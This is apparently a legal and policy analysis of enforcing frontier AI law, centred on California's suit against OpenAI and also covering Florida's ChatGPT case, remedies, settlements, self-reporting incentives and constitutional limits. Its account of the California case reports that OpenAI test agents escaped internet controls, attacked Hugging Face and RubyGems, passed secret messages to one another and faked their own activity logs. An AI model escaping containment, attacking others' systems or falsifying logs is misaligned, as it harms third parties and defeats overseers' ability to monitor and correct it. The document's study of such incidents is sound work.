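| Escape | Models in testing got past controls meant to keep them off the internet | OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous, and its test environment was flawed |
| Attack | Hugging Face's logs show about 17,600 attacker actions | About 700 agents took part, out of some 1,200 that used a shared message board |
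| Detection | OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July | OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack |
| Monitoring | OpenAI says it has strengthened its monitoring since July | OpenAI had not built the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for |

The most damaging allegation may be that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI's reply, as quoted by Boone, does not address these numbers. The gap does not prove concealment, because OpenAI may have used a broader definition of losing control when it answered the state, or left minor cases out of its public reports. The state will need OpenAI's definition and the date of each incident to show that the public figure was misleading.

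California is asking the court to stop the practices, end the alleged nuisance, order the return of improperly obtained money, and take any profits OpenAI made from the violations. It also requests $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the UCL. The demand for profits depends on a recent change in the law. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held that the UCL allows courts to return money to the people who lost it, but not to take a company's other profits. Since 2024, a separate statute has allowed the Attorney General to ask for those profits.

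### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. He added that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is common. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain the models through written instructions. This could help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. But it could also help the state prove that the attack was foreseeable, since a developer that knew the problem was common had more reason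 to check its own test environment. The improvements since July cannot make an earlier false statement true, so they matter mostly to whether the court needs to issue an order.

No court has ruled on any of the allegations. Bonta repeated them in a newsletter, which The News International covered on 23 November in *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in California ordinarily has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's first filing may not come before mid-December.

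### Why California may have left out SB 53

The complaint's first page cites the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against nuisances. It does not cite SB 53, and press accounts of the suit list only those two claims. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, by arguing that violating it is an "unlawful" business practice under the UCL. Bonta has not publicly explained the choice, so the possible reasons below are inferences.

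One explanation is that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Pho (2026) reached the same conclusion in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53.

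This explanation omits METR's finding, also reported by Mission Local, that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Such deception could make the attack reportable even though nobody was hurt, but the state would still have to prove a materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also penalises a developer that breaks its own safety framework, even if no incident occurred. California alleges that OpenAI's monitoring broke the company's framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The state therefore seems to have had at least one plausible SB 53 claim and chosen not to make it prominent.

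The most convincing reason to sue under general law is that it offers wider remedies. SB 53's penalty section provides only for money, while the UCL and nuisance law allow the court to order OpenAI to change how it runs its tests. The UCL also has no exemption for misleading statements made in good faith, and a judge decides the whole case without a jury.

The potential penalties are a weaker reason to sue under general law unless the court counts many violations. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If the court instead counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, the maximum would be $88 million. Counting each customer who received a misleading statement could raise it much further, but the state would need evidence of how many there were.

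The state also loses little for now by leaving out SB 53. The limitation period is probably one year, so Bonta would have until the summer of 2027 to add a claim about the July attack.

OpenAI could cite SB 53 as a defence, arguing that the California Legislature decided which incidents matter and left this kind out. Under *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the state cannot use the UCL against conduct that another law permits. But the California Supreme Court held in the same case that a law does not permit conduct merely by failing to prohibit it. SB 53 limits which incidents a developer must report, but that limit does not authorise a developer's agents to break into other companies' computers.

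### Florida's case about ChatGPT

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children dependent on it. Florida points to advertisements that recommend ChatGPT for health care and running a farm without disclosing that it can be wrong. Florida filed the suit more than a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it does not concern that attack. By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to Boone.

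Florida's complaint has ten counts. Four accuse OpenAI of deceiving or treating consumers unfairly, and the rest allege public nuisance, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence (two counts) and product liability (also two). According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, the product liability counts are the most consequential because they would require a court to treat a chatbot as a product. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design no matter how careful it was.

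| | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Testing experimental agents, and statements about that testing | Designing and marketing ChatGPT |
| Defendants | Two OpenAI entities and 100 unnamed defendants | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman |
| Claims | UCL and public nuisance | Ten counts |
| Penalty per violation | $2,500 from each defendant | Up to $10,000 |
| Other money | Restitution and profits | Damages and profits |

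The Florida figures come from PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida's higher penalty, unlike California's, requires the state to show that the violation was wilful, meaning that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

Florida will probably have more trouble than California proving what caused the harm. In California's case, the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own systems. In Florida's, a shooter or a suicidal person made choices after talking to ChatGPT, and OpenAI can argue that each incident had other causes. The deception counts avoid much of this difficulty because they depend on what OpenAI told customers, not on what any one user did next.

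### Whether executives can be personally liable

An executive can be liable for a company's wrongs if they directed or took part in them, but not merely because of their job. In *People v. Toomey* (1984), a California appeal court upheld UCL penalties against a company president who had controlled its misleading sales practices.

Florida alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features to release. If it can prove this with internal messages or testimony, its claim will be much stronger than one based on his position alone. Florida's account of Altman's character partly relies on a New Yorker article, which is useful background but poor evidence at a trial because the people it quotes were not under oath.

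Florida also has to persuade the court that it has power over Altman, who lives in California. Florida's courts generally can't hear claims against out-of-state executives for what they did elsewhere on behalf of a company, except in cases of fraud or other intentional misconduct. That may partly explain why Florida describes Altman's conduct as "reckless and willful".

California has not named any executive as a defendant. Its suit includes 100 unnamed defendants, placeholders that California plaintiffs routinely use so they can add people as they learn who was responsible. The state could still add any executive it finds approved the tests despite warnings. It could not do so under SB 53, whose penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

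Personal liability could deter managers who expect to leave before their company pays a fine. It could also discourage capable people from taking responsibility for safety, if signing a risk assessment made them easier to sue than colleagues who stayed out of the decision. A court can limit this effect by requiring proof that the executive knew about the danger or the deception.

### Objections to the nuisance claims

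For decades, states have sued makers of harmful products for public nuisance, with mixed results. The companies usually argue that nuisance law protects only rights the public shares, that a defendant must control the thing causing the harm, that the state must prove the defendant caused the harm, and that judges should not use nuisance law to regulate an industry.

Two state supreme courts accepted the argument about shared rights. In 2008 Rhode Island's court overturned a jury verdict against makers of lead paint, reasoning that a child's right not to be poisoned belongs to that child and not to the public. Oklahoma's used similar reasoning in 2021 to throw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids. But a California appeal court held in *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017) that the community has a shared interest in housing that does not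 poison children.

Bonta can cite *ConAgra* as a precedent, but the attack on Hugging Face alone fits it badly because the direct victim was one company. The RubyGems allegations help the state more, since many programmers depend on that library and could not register for several days. The state argues more broadly that OpenAI endangers everyone who relies on internet-connected computers. A court might accept that the public shares an interest in a working internet, but the state would still have to show that the danger was substantial, not merely conceivable.

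The Rhode Island and Oklahoma courts both relied on the fact that the manufacturers no longer controlled their products when people were harmed. In *ConAgra*, the California court held that control at the time of the harm was unnecessary if the company had helped to create the hazard. It found three companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger. OpenAI is in a weaker position than any of those companies because it was still running the agents when they attacked. It can argue that the agents acted against their instructions, but the state alleges that OpenAI knew they might and failed to contain them. Lack of control is a more useful argument for OpenAI in Florida, where ChatGPT's users decided what to do with its answers. In 2001 a Florida appeal court upheld the dismissal of a county's nuisance suit against gun makers.

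In 2021, a judge ruled against several California counties and the city of Oakland in an opioid trial because they had not shown that the manufacturers' misleading marketing caused doctors to write inappropriate prescriptions. San Francisco won its case against the pharmacy chain Walgreens the next year, when a federal judge found the company liable for filling suspicious prescriptions without proper checks. California's nuisance claim is closer to the Walgreens case because it concerns how OpenAI ran its own operations. The state can trace the July attack through logs, but it will have to trace each of the other incidents it relies on separately.

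The argument about regulation is the hardest for California to answer. The Oklahoma court warned that judges could use nuisance law to make policy that belongs to legislators. OpenAI could add that California's Legislature has already considered frontier AI and chosen a law based mainly on disclosure. Bonta can reply that the Legislature also wrote the nuisance statute, kept its terms deliberately general, and did not exempt AI companies.

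The remedy makes the problem worse for the state. In *ConAgra*, the companies had to pay for inspecting homes and removing lead paint, a task that could be completed, and they eventually settled for $305 million. Once OpenAI has stopped an escaped agent, there may be nothing left to remove, so an order to end the nuisance would have to govern tests that the company has not yet designed. A judge who doubts that a court can supervise those tests may prefer to decide the case on the UCL claim, which the state can win by proving that OpenAI misdescribed how it ran earlier tests.

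## Orders, settlements and negotiated compliance

A developer that pays a fine can keep running the same tests on the same model. To change a company's conduct, courts and regulators use other remedies, some imposed and some negotiated. California is seeking several of these remedies against OpenAI.

| Remedy | What it is | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | A court order to do something or stop doing it | Changes conduct before anyone is hurt |
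| Interim measure | A temporary order before the final decision | Stops a release while officials investigate |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | An order limiting or ending the supply of a model | Cuts off users and revenue |
| Binding commitments | Promises that a company offers and an authority makes compulsory | Fixes a problem without proof of a breach |
| Consent decree | A settlement that a judge approves and can enforce | Sets detailed duties for years |
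| Outside monitor | An independent person or firm that checks compliance | Finds breaches that officials would miss |
| Surrender of profits | Payment of what the company gained | Removes the gain, but only in cases the state detects |
| Model deletion | Destruction of a model built on unlawfully used data | Stops the company from keeping the benefit |

American courts can issue a preliminary injunction within weeks of a complaint. A California judge considers both the state's chance of winning and the harm to each side in the meantime. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a statute specifically allows injunctions and the government will probably win, the judge presumes that the public would suffer the greater harm. The state would have this advantage under the Unfair Competition Law but not under SB 53. New York's Attorney General can seek an injunction under section 63(12)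 of the Executive Law, but must show repeated or persistent illegality.

A court order must be specific enough for the company to know what would violate it. A judge could hardly enforce an order to "test safely", but could enforce a ban on running hacking tests on any computer with a route to the internet. That ban might be useless a year later if the company has changed how it tests. The judge could instead order a procedure, such as having an outside evaluator try to break out of each new test environment before the company uses it.

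### Measures and commitments in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a provider:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
- mitigation of a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
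- restricting the model's supply, withdrawing it or recalling it

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request made under Article 93. Article 93(1)(a) does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most advanced models. The Commission would therefore normally have to evaluate a model before using Article 93 to demand better safeguards.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by offering commitments. In 2009, Microsoft did so by promising Windows users a choice of web browsers. It then left the choice out of a Windows update for 14 months. The Commission had relied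 on Microsoft to report on its own compliance, and fined it €561 million in 2013.

The AI Act gives the European Commission weaker powers against a company that breaks a commitment. Article 101 does not expressly make breaking a commitment a ground for a fine. The Commission can reopen the proceedings under Regulation 2026/1755, but it may then have to prove the original breach, so it would be wise to secure the evidence before accepting a commitment.

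The Commission can order interim measures under Article 5(3) of the same regulation, such as keeping a model off the market, only if it has initial evidence of a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration for them. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), providers have the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules. Those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to comment on a measure, but in urgent cases officials can act first and hear the company afterwards.

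A provider could challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The Commission adopted the regulation under parts of the Act on evaluations and the procedure for fines, and Article 93 does not mention interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model without opening proceedings.

An early restriction can get results quickly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT over its use of personal data (Reed, Austria and colleagues, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026). OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

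### Models used internally or released for download

Withdrawal works best on a model that runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can switch it off for everyone. It does much less about a model that only the company's staff use, because a company that hasn't supplied a model to anyone has nothing to withdraw from the market. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

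The Commission would do better to request mitigation, such as isolating the model or removing its access to hacking tools. It would first have to establish that the EU AI Act applies. Recital 97 excludes a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company might struggle to rely on this exclusion if the model writes much of the code for a product the company sells in Europe, or if the model's agents break into other people's computers. An American injunction avoids this problem because it binds the company, so a judge can forbid the company to run a model whether or not the model is on any market.

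Once a provider has released a model's weights for download, an order cannot recall the copies already made. The provider can delete its own files and ask hosting platforms to remove theirs, which makes the model harder for new users to find. But anyone who has the weights can run, modify and share them without contacting the provider. For these models, an interim measure that prevents release may therefore be more effective than a recall soon afterwards.

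### Deleting a model

Since 2019, the FTC has required companies to delete models. According to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook, to destroy algorithms derived from that data in 2019. A later settlement gave the photo app Everalbum 90 days to destroy every model developed even partly with illegally collected user data. The law firm Mintz (2024) writes that the company confirmed the deletion in January 2022.

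Christina Lee, a legal scholar whose work Jotwell reviews, finds that regulators use model deletion on two different principles. In Everalbum's case, deletion took away the benefit of unlawfully obtained data. Regulators could also order deletion because a model causes harm in use, much as they might recall a dangerous product.

Ordering a company to delete a model's weights would rarely suit a case about an escaped agent. The company could lawfully train a similar model, and investigators would lose evidence they need to replay the incident. A court could instead order the company to keep the weights offline and run them only with permission.

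### The Facebook orders

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC privacy allegations without paying anything. It accepted an order that barred it from misrepresenting users' control over their data and required it to run a reasonable privacy programme. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) notes, in reporting another case, that the FTC cannot fine companies for many first-time deceptions. By agreeing to the order, Facebook exposed itself to civil penalties if it deceived users again.

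The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook broke the order almost at once. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed from its main privacy page a notice that friends' apps could obtain a user's information, but kept sharing that information. It announced in 2014 that it would stop, but allegedly did not fully stop until at least June 2018.

PricewaterhouseCoopers, the outside assessor that was supposed to catch such problems, reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working, although Cambridge Analytica had already obtained data on millions of users. The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after newspapers exposed the affair.

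Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion, about a month's revenue, and to accept a stricter order lasting 20 years. The new assessor had to test the privacy programme independently instead of relying mainly on what managers said, and the FTC could remove the assessor. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance every quarter and faced personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate. Consumer Reports (2019) said this was not enough to make a real difference. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the deal. One, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left in place the advertising business that had rewarded Facebook for collecting data.

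In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, now called Meta, had broken the second order too. This time the assessor had found several gaps in the privacy programme, so the stricter oversight produced better information. The FTC proposed to bar Meta from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed full compliance in writing.

Meta replied that only a court could change the order. MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* explains that the parties had attached the order to a judgment that a federal judge approved in 2020, and that they disagreed about whether this gave the judge control over the order. An appeals court sent the question back to the judge in May 2025. According to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026), the government argues that Meta knew when it settled that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders.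 The FTC's *Litigation Status Report* (2026) records a further round of briefs between February and May 2026, three years after the proposal.

A judge's control can also protect an order from a change of government. In 2026 the Justice Department asked to end a 2019 decree about children's data that binds TikTok. The judge would not end it on the department's request alone, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*. A decree against a frontier developer should therefore stay under a court's supervision. Because frontier models change too fast for a three-year argument about procedure, the decree should also specify who can propose changes, on what evidence and how quickly the judge will decide.

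#### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026, days into a trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states and territories over harm to teenagers. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that an independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the settlement works.

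Meta will pay about $5 billion of the roughly $17 billion total, and further tighten its limits on teenagers' use, only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable payments and restrictions. A similar clause could be useful with frontier developers, because each may refuse to slow its testing or releases while its rivals carry on, but the strictest terms may never take effect if one rival refuses.

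A company that settles with one authority may still have to pay another, and the more often this happens, the less companies gain by settling early. After Meta settled with the FTC for $5 billion, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over its statements about privacy, including some made after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

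### Persuasion and punishment

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that regulators should normally begin with persuasion and escalate only if a company does not cooperate. They picture the sanctions as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with advice and warnings. The next levels are civil penalties and then criminal ones, and the top is the loss of the company's licence to operate.

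They argue that companies obey the law for different reasons, and a regulator cannot tell in advance which ones mean to comply. If it punishes every company, those that meant to comply become resentful and share less information. If it only persuades, the others exploit it. A regulator that cooperates first, punishes companies that cheat and forgives those that reform gives both kinds a reason to comply. Persuasion works because companies know that penalties will follow if talks fail, up to a severe final sanction.

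The theory requires a regulator that deals with the same companies repeatedly, can tell whether they are cooperating, and has several sanctions it is willing to use. Ayres and Braithwaite also worry that a friendly regulator may become too close to the industry, so they want public interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and take part in negotiations.

The EU comes closest to this design, with dialogue, information requests, evaluations, fines and withdrawal from the market. Christoph writes that companies that sign the voluntary code of practice can expect more trust and fewer questions than those that do not. He also warns that if early dialogues end in vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation. SB 53 has almost no enforcement pyramid, since the Attorney General can only request voluntary compliance or sue for up to $1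 million, although the Unfair Competition Law adds a higher step.

Critics have attacked several of the theory's assumptions. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that climbing the pyramid step by step can be wrong when the risk is catastrophic, and that companies often break rules for reasons that more pressure will not change. Christine Parker, who studied Australia's competition regulator, described a "compliance trap" that arises when politicians and the public do not see a breach as morally serious. Heavy penalties then provoke a backlash against the regulator, but without them companies treat the law as a minor cost.

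Escalation is harder to apply to autonomous models because it relies on a breach revealing something about the company's attitude. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, argue that one breach by an agent says little about whether it will do the same again, and that companies may be unable to foresee or control what an agent does. A regulator could therefore punish a careful company or reassure a careless one. It can reduce this risk by judging what staff did, such as whether they investigated alerts, instead of what the agent did.

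The theory holds despite the objection about catastrophic risk, because a regulator can start with stronger measures when the danger is serious. The policy of the UK's data protection regulator, which Reed and colleagues quote, calls for gradual escalation but allows the strongest powers at once in high-risk cases. Persuasion alone has a poor record. In the American study of paper mills, formal notices without fines had no detectable effect. A regulator of frontier developers should probably use persuasion for unclear wording and late paperwork, and go straight to an order when a company keeps running a test that it cannot contain.

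### The incentive to hide an incident

Suppose staff at a developer ignore its safety framework and a critical safety incident follows. Nobody outside notices. The company must now choose between reporting the incident and staying silent. Let

- *F* be the penalty for breaking the framework, $1 million
- *r* be the probability that the state imposes it after a report, 0.6
- *d* be the probability that the state discovers a hidden incident, 0.1
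- *C* be the extra penalty for not reporting, $1 million under SB 53

If the state always penalises an incident it discovers, a report costs the company *r* × *F* = $600,000 on average and silence costs *d* × (*F* + *C*) = $200,000, so a company that cared only about money would not report the incident.

The state can remove this advantage by raising the penalty for concealment to $5 million, cutting the penalty for companies that report to about $333,000, or raising the chance of discovery to 30 per cent.

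A company has much more reason to stay silent if a report can lead to a larger lawsuit. If it risked $100 million under general consumer law, reporting would cost $60 million on average and silence about $10 million. The penalty for concealment would have to be $500 million to make up the difference. California's complaint against OpenAI relies on the company's own count of how often it lost control of its agents, and other developers may decide to count less carefully.

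#### Lower penalties for companies that report

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a state can offer a discount for self-reporting without weakening deterrence. If a company that plans to hide its breach expects to pay $200,000, the state can set the discount so that a company that reports expects to pay slightly less. Breaking the framework is then hardly any cheaper than before, but the state learns of the incident and saves the cost of finding it.

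The EPA waives the part of a penalty based on the violation's seriousness if a company finds the violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it. If the company meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way, the EPA reduces that part by 75 per cent. The company may still have to pay back what it gained from the violation, and repeat violations do not qualify. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a judge could give credit for a prompt report, but neither law guarantees any, so a company cannot rely on it.

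The larger reduction for systematic checks matters because a company can also avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Reed and colleagues point out that close monitoring creates evidence against a company, while minimal monitoring lets it plausibly claim ignorance. A reduction helps only a company that has noticed the incident, so the state also needs to penalise developers that neglect the monitoring they promised in their frameworks.

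#### Penalties for concealment and the chance of discovery

Penalties for concealment can be far heavier when individuals are liable, and a manager who might be prosecuted has a reason to report even when silence is cheaper for the company. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the breach secret for a year. It later paid the states $148 million, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a crime.

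Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery. If 36 people know about an incident and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of telling the state, there is about a 30 per cent chance that the state will hear of it, which is enough to make reporting worthwhile in the first example. The real chance may be lower, since colleagues influence one another and a company can limit who knows.

#### Confidential reporting in aviation

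American pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, does not use the reports to penalise anyone, except after accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and meets certain other conditions.

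Aviation's system for reporting errors is hard to copy for frontier AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of large developers, so removing a company's name from a report would often not hide its identity. A pilot who reports an honest error has rarely profited from it, whereas a developer may have saved months by skipping a safeguard.

A confidential system would work better for events that companies do not have to report, such as an agent escaping from a test without injuring or deceiving anyone. The state would give up little by promising not to use those reports as evidence, because without the promise it would probably never receive them. It should still be able to prove a violation from other records, so that a company could not protect itself from a lawsuit by reporting first.

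## Constitutional and federal limits on a state enforcer

A developer that broke a state's frontier AI law can escape the penalty if the law conflicts with the US Constitution or federal law, or if the state's courts have no power over the company. It can also challenge the law in court before the state sues. In December 2025 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California's Attorney General over Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The court let the company sue because California, although it had taken no action against xAI, would not rule out doing so, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

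### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. SB 53 compels speech, because developers have to publish frameworks and transparency reports. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply to such a law:

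- Under strict scrutiny, the usual test when a law dictates what someone says, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive it.
- For commercial speech, *Central Hudson* (1980) requires a substantial interest, a law that directly advances it, and no more regulation than necessary.
- *Zauderer* (1985) lets a state compel commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.

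A developer would rely on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they moderated content such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement because it made companies address politically charged topics in categories the state had chosen. California later agreed not to enforce it. The same court blocked a law that made online services report on risks to children, because businesses had to "opine on" those risks.

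SB 53 arguably does something similar. It requires developers to use the state's definition of catastrophic risk to discuss whether their products could contribute to more than 50 deaths, and experts disagree about how likely that is. The disagreement can be scientific rather than political. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in fried food, because scientists disputed the danger.

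California has a good reply in *X Corp.* itself, where the judges suggested that a state may require companies to disclose their existing policies. A safety framework largely describes the company's own procedures. The company picks its own thresholds and does not have to agree with the state that the danger is great.

The ruling on xAI's request to block AB 2013 also helps California slightly. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal found that the training-data summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare models. He seemed inclined to regard them as factual and uncontroversial, but he chose the *Central Hudson* test over the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He refused to block the law but wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to excerpts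 in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse him, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. A brief supporting the state in *XAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) argues for *Zauderer*. If the Ninth Circuit agrees, SB 53 will be much easier to defend.

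SB 53 is more exposed to a free speech challenge than AB 2013 because a risk assessment contains judgements as well as facts. Two California climate laws that business groups challenged on free speech grounds show the difference. The US District Court for the Central District of California refused to block either law in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked the law that requires reports on climate-related financial risk, but not the one that requires emissions figures.

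Reports that go only to the government are safer from a First Amendment challenge. Judge Bernal distinguished them from statements that a company must make directly to the public, which normally face strict scrutiny unless they are commercial speech. Incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use should therefore be easier to defend than a published transparency report.

#### Misleading statements and broken promises

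The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech, so the state has a strong case if a developer lies to business customers about its safeguards. It protects political speech more strongly, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down a California ban on deceptive AI-made election content. An executive's essay about whether AI could cause human extinction is much closer to political speech than to advertising, so a penalty for it would probably fail.

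Press releases and open letters fall between the two. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court treated Nike's public defence of its factories as commercial speech because it made factual claims about the company's own operations to an audience that included customers. A developer's public claim that it isolates its test environments fits that description well.

A penalty for departing from a framework punishes conduct rather than speech. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court similarly allowed a source to sue a newspaper for breaking its promise to keep his name secret. A developer could respond that the newspaper made its promise freely, while SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework, but the state doesn't dictate most of the commitments in that framework.

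Legislators can make such a law less open to legal challenge by requiring companies to publish facts, such as which tests they ran, what the results were and who approved the release, and to send their judgements about risk to the regulator in confidence. The public would then learn less. Legislators could also expressly limit the rule on misleading statements to factual claims about a company's own models and practices, which would rule out very few cases worth bringing.

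xAI also claimed that the state was taking its trade secrets through AB 2013 without paying for them. Judge Bernal found the claim too general because xAI had not identified what was special about its datasets. The same claim would be even weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets.

### Fair notice

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a law to tell ordinary people what it forbids and not to let officials enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this test less strictly to laws that regulate business and carry only civil penalties, and more strictly to laws that affect speech (*Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside*, 1982). SB 53 regulates business and carries only civil penalties, but it also affects speech, so the state will argue for the looser standard and developers for the stricter one.

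SB 53 probably gives adequate notice even though it does not define "severity." A judge considers severity only to choose a penalty below a published maximum, not to decide whether the company broke the law. In *United States v. Batchelder* (1979), a criminal case, the Supreme Court held that a statute gives adequate notice if it clearly defines the prohibited conduct and the range of punishment.

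A framework that the developer wrote itself causes more difficulty. The EPA fined General Electric $25,000 over its handling of a toxic chemical. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the agency's reading of its own rule but cancelled the fine, because the company could not have worked out that reading in advance. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a court could likewise adopt the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework but refuse to penalise OpenAI for what it did before the ruling.

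But General Electric was interpreting somebody else's rule, whereas a developer wrote its own framework and can amend it at any time. The developer's internal messages may also show how its staff understood the disputed sentence. If the staff understood it as the state does, the company had actual notice and the defence should fail.

Judge Bernal took a similarly practical view of AB 2013. xAI objected that the law does not define "dataset", but it used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint. The company also asked whether the law covers systems licensed from other developers, and the judge declined to answer because xAI had not shown that it had any. Both rulings were provisional. They suggest that a developer has a better chance if it identifies one ambiguous sentence that affected a real decision than if it lists hypothetical questions.

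A legislature can remove much of this defence by listing the factors that determine severity, as California's Unfair Competition Law does, and by requiring frameworks specific enough for an outsider to check. It could also let a developer ask the regulator in advance what a provision of its framework requires. A developer that didn't ask would then find it hard to argue that it was surprised by the regulator's interpretation.

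### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not unduly burden that commerce. The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), concerned California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost.

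The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' challenge and rejected their proposed rule that a state law is invalid whenever it has substantial effects on business outside the state. A law that discriminates against out-of-state companies is still almost always invalid. If a law treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike, a company can argue under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) that the law's burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The justices disagreed about how to apply that balancing test, but most kept it.

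A developer in Texas would point out that the pork law concerned pork sold in California. SB 53 covers how a company tests a model on its own premises, even if no Californian ever uses that model. *Ross* left room to challenge a state law that directly regulates dealings with no connection to the state. In 2015, before *Ross*, the Ninth Circuit struck down the part of a California law that required royalties on art sales in other states.

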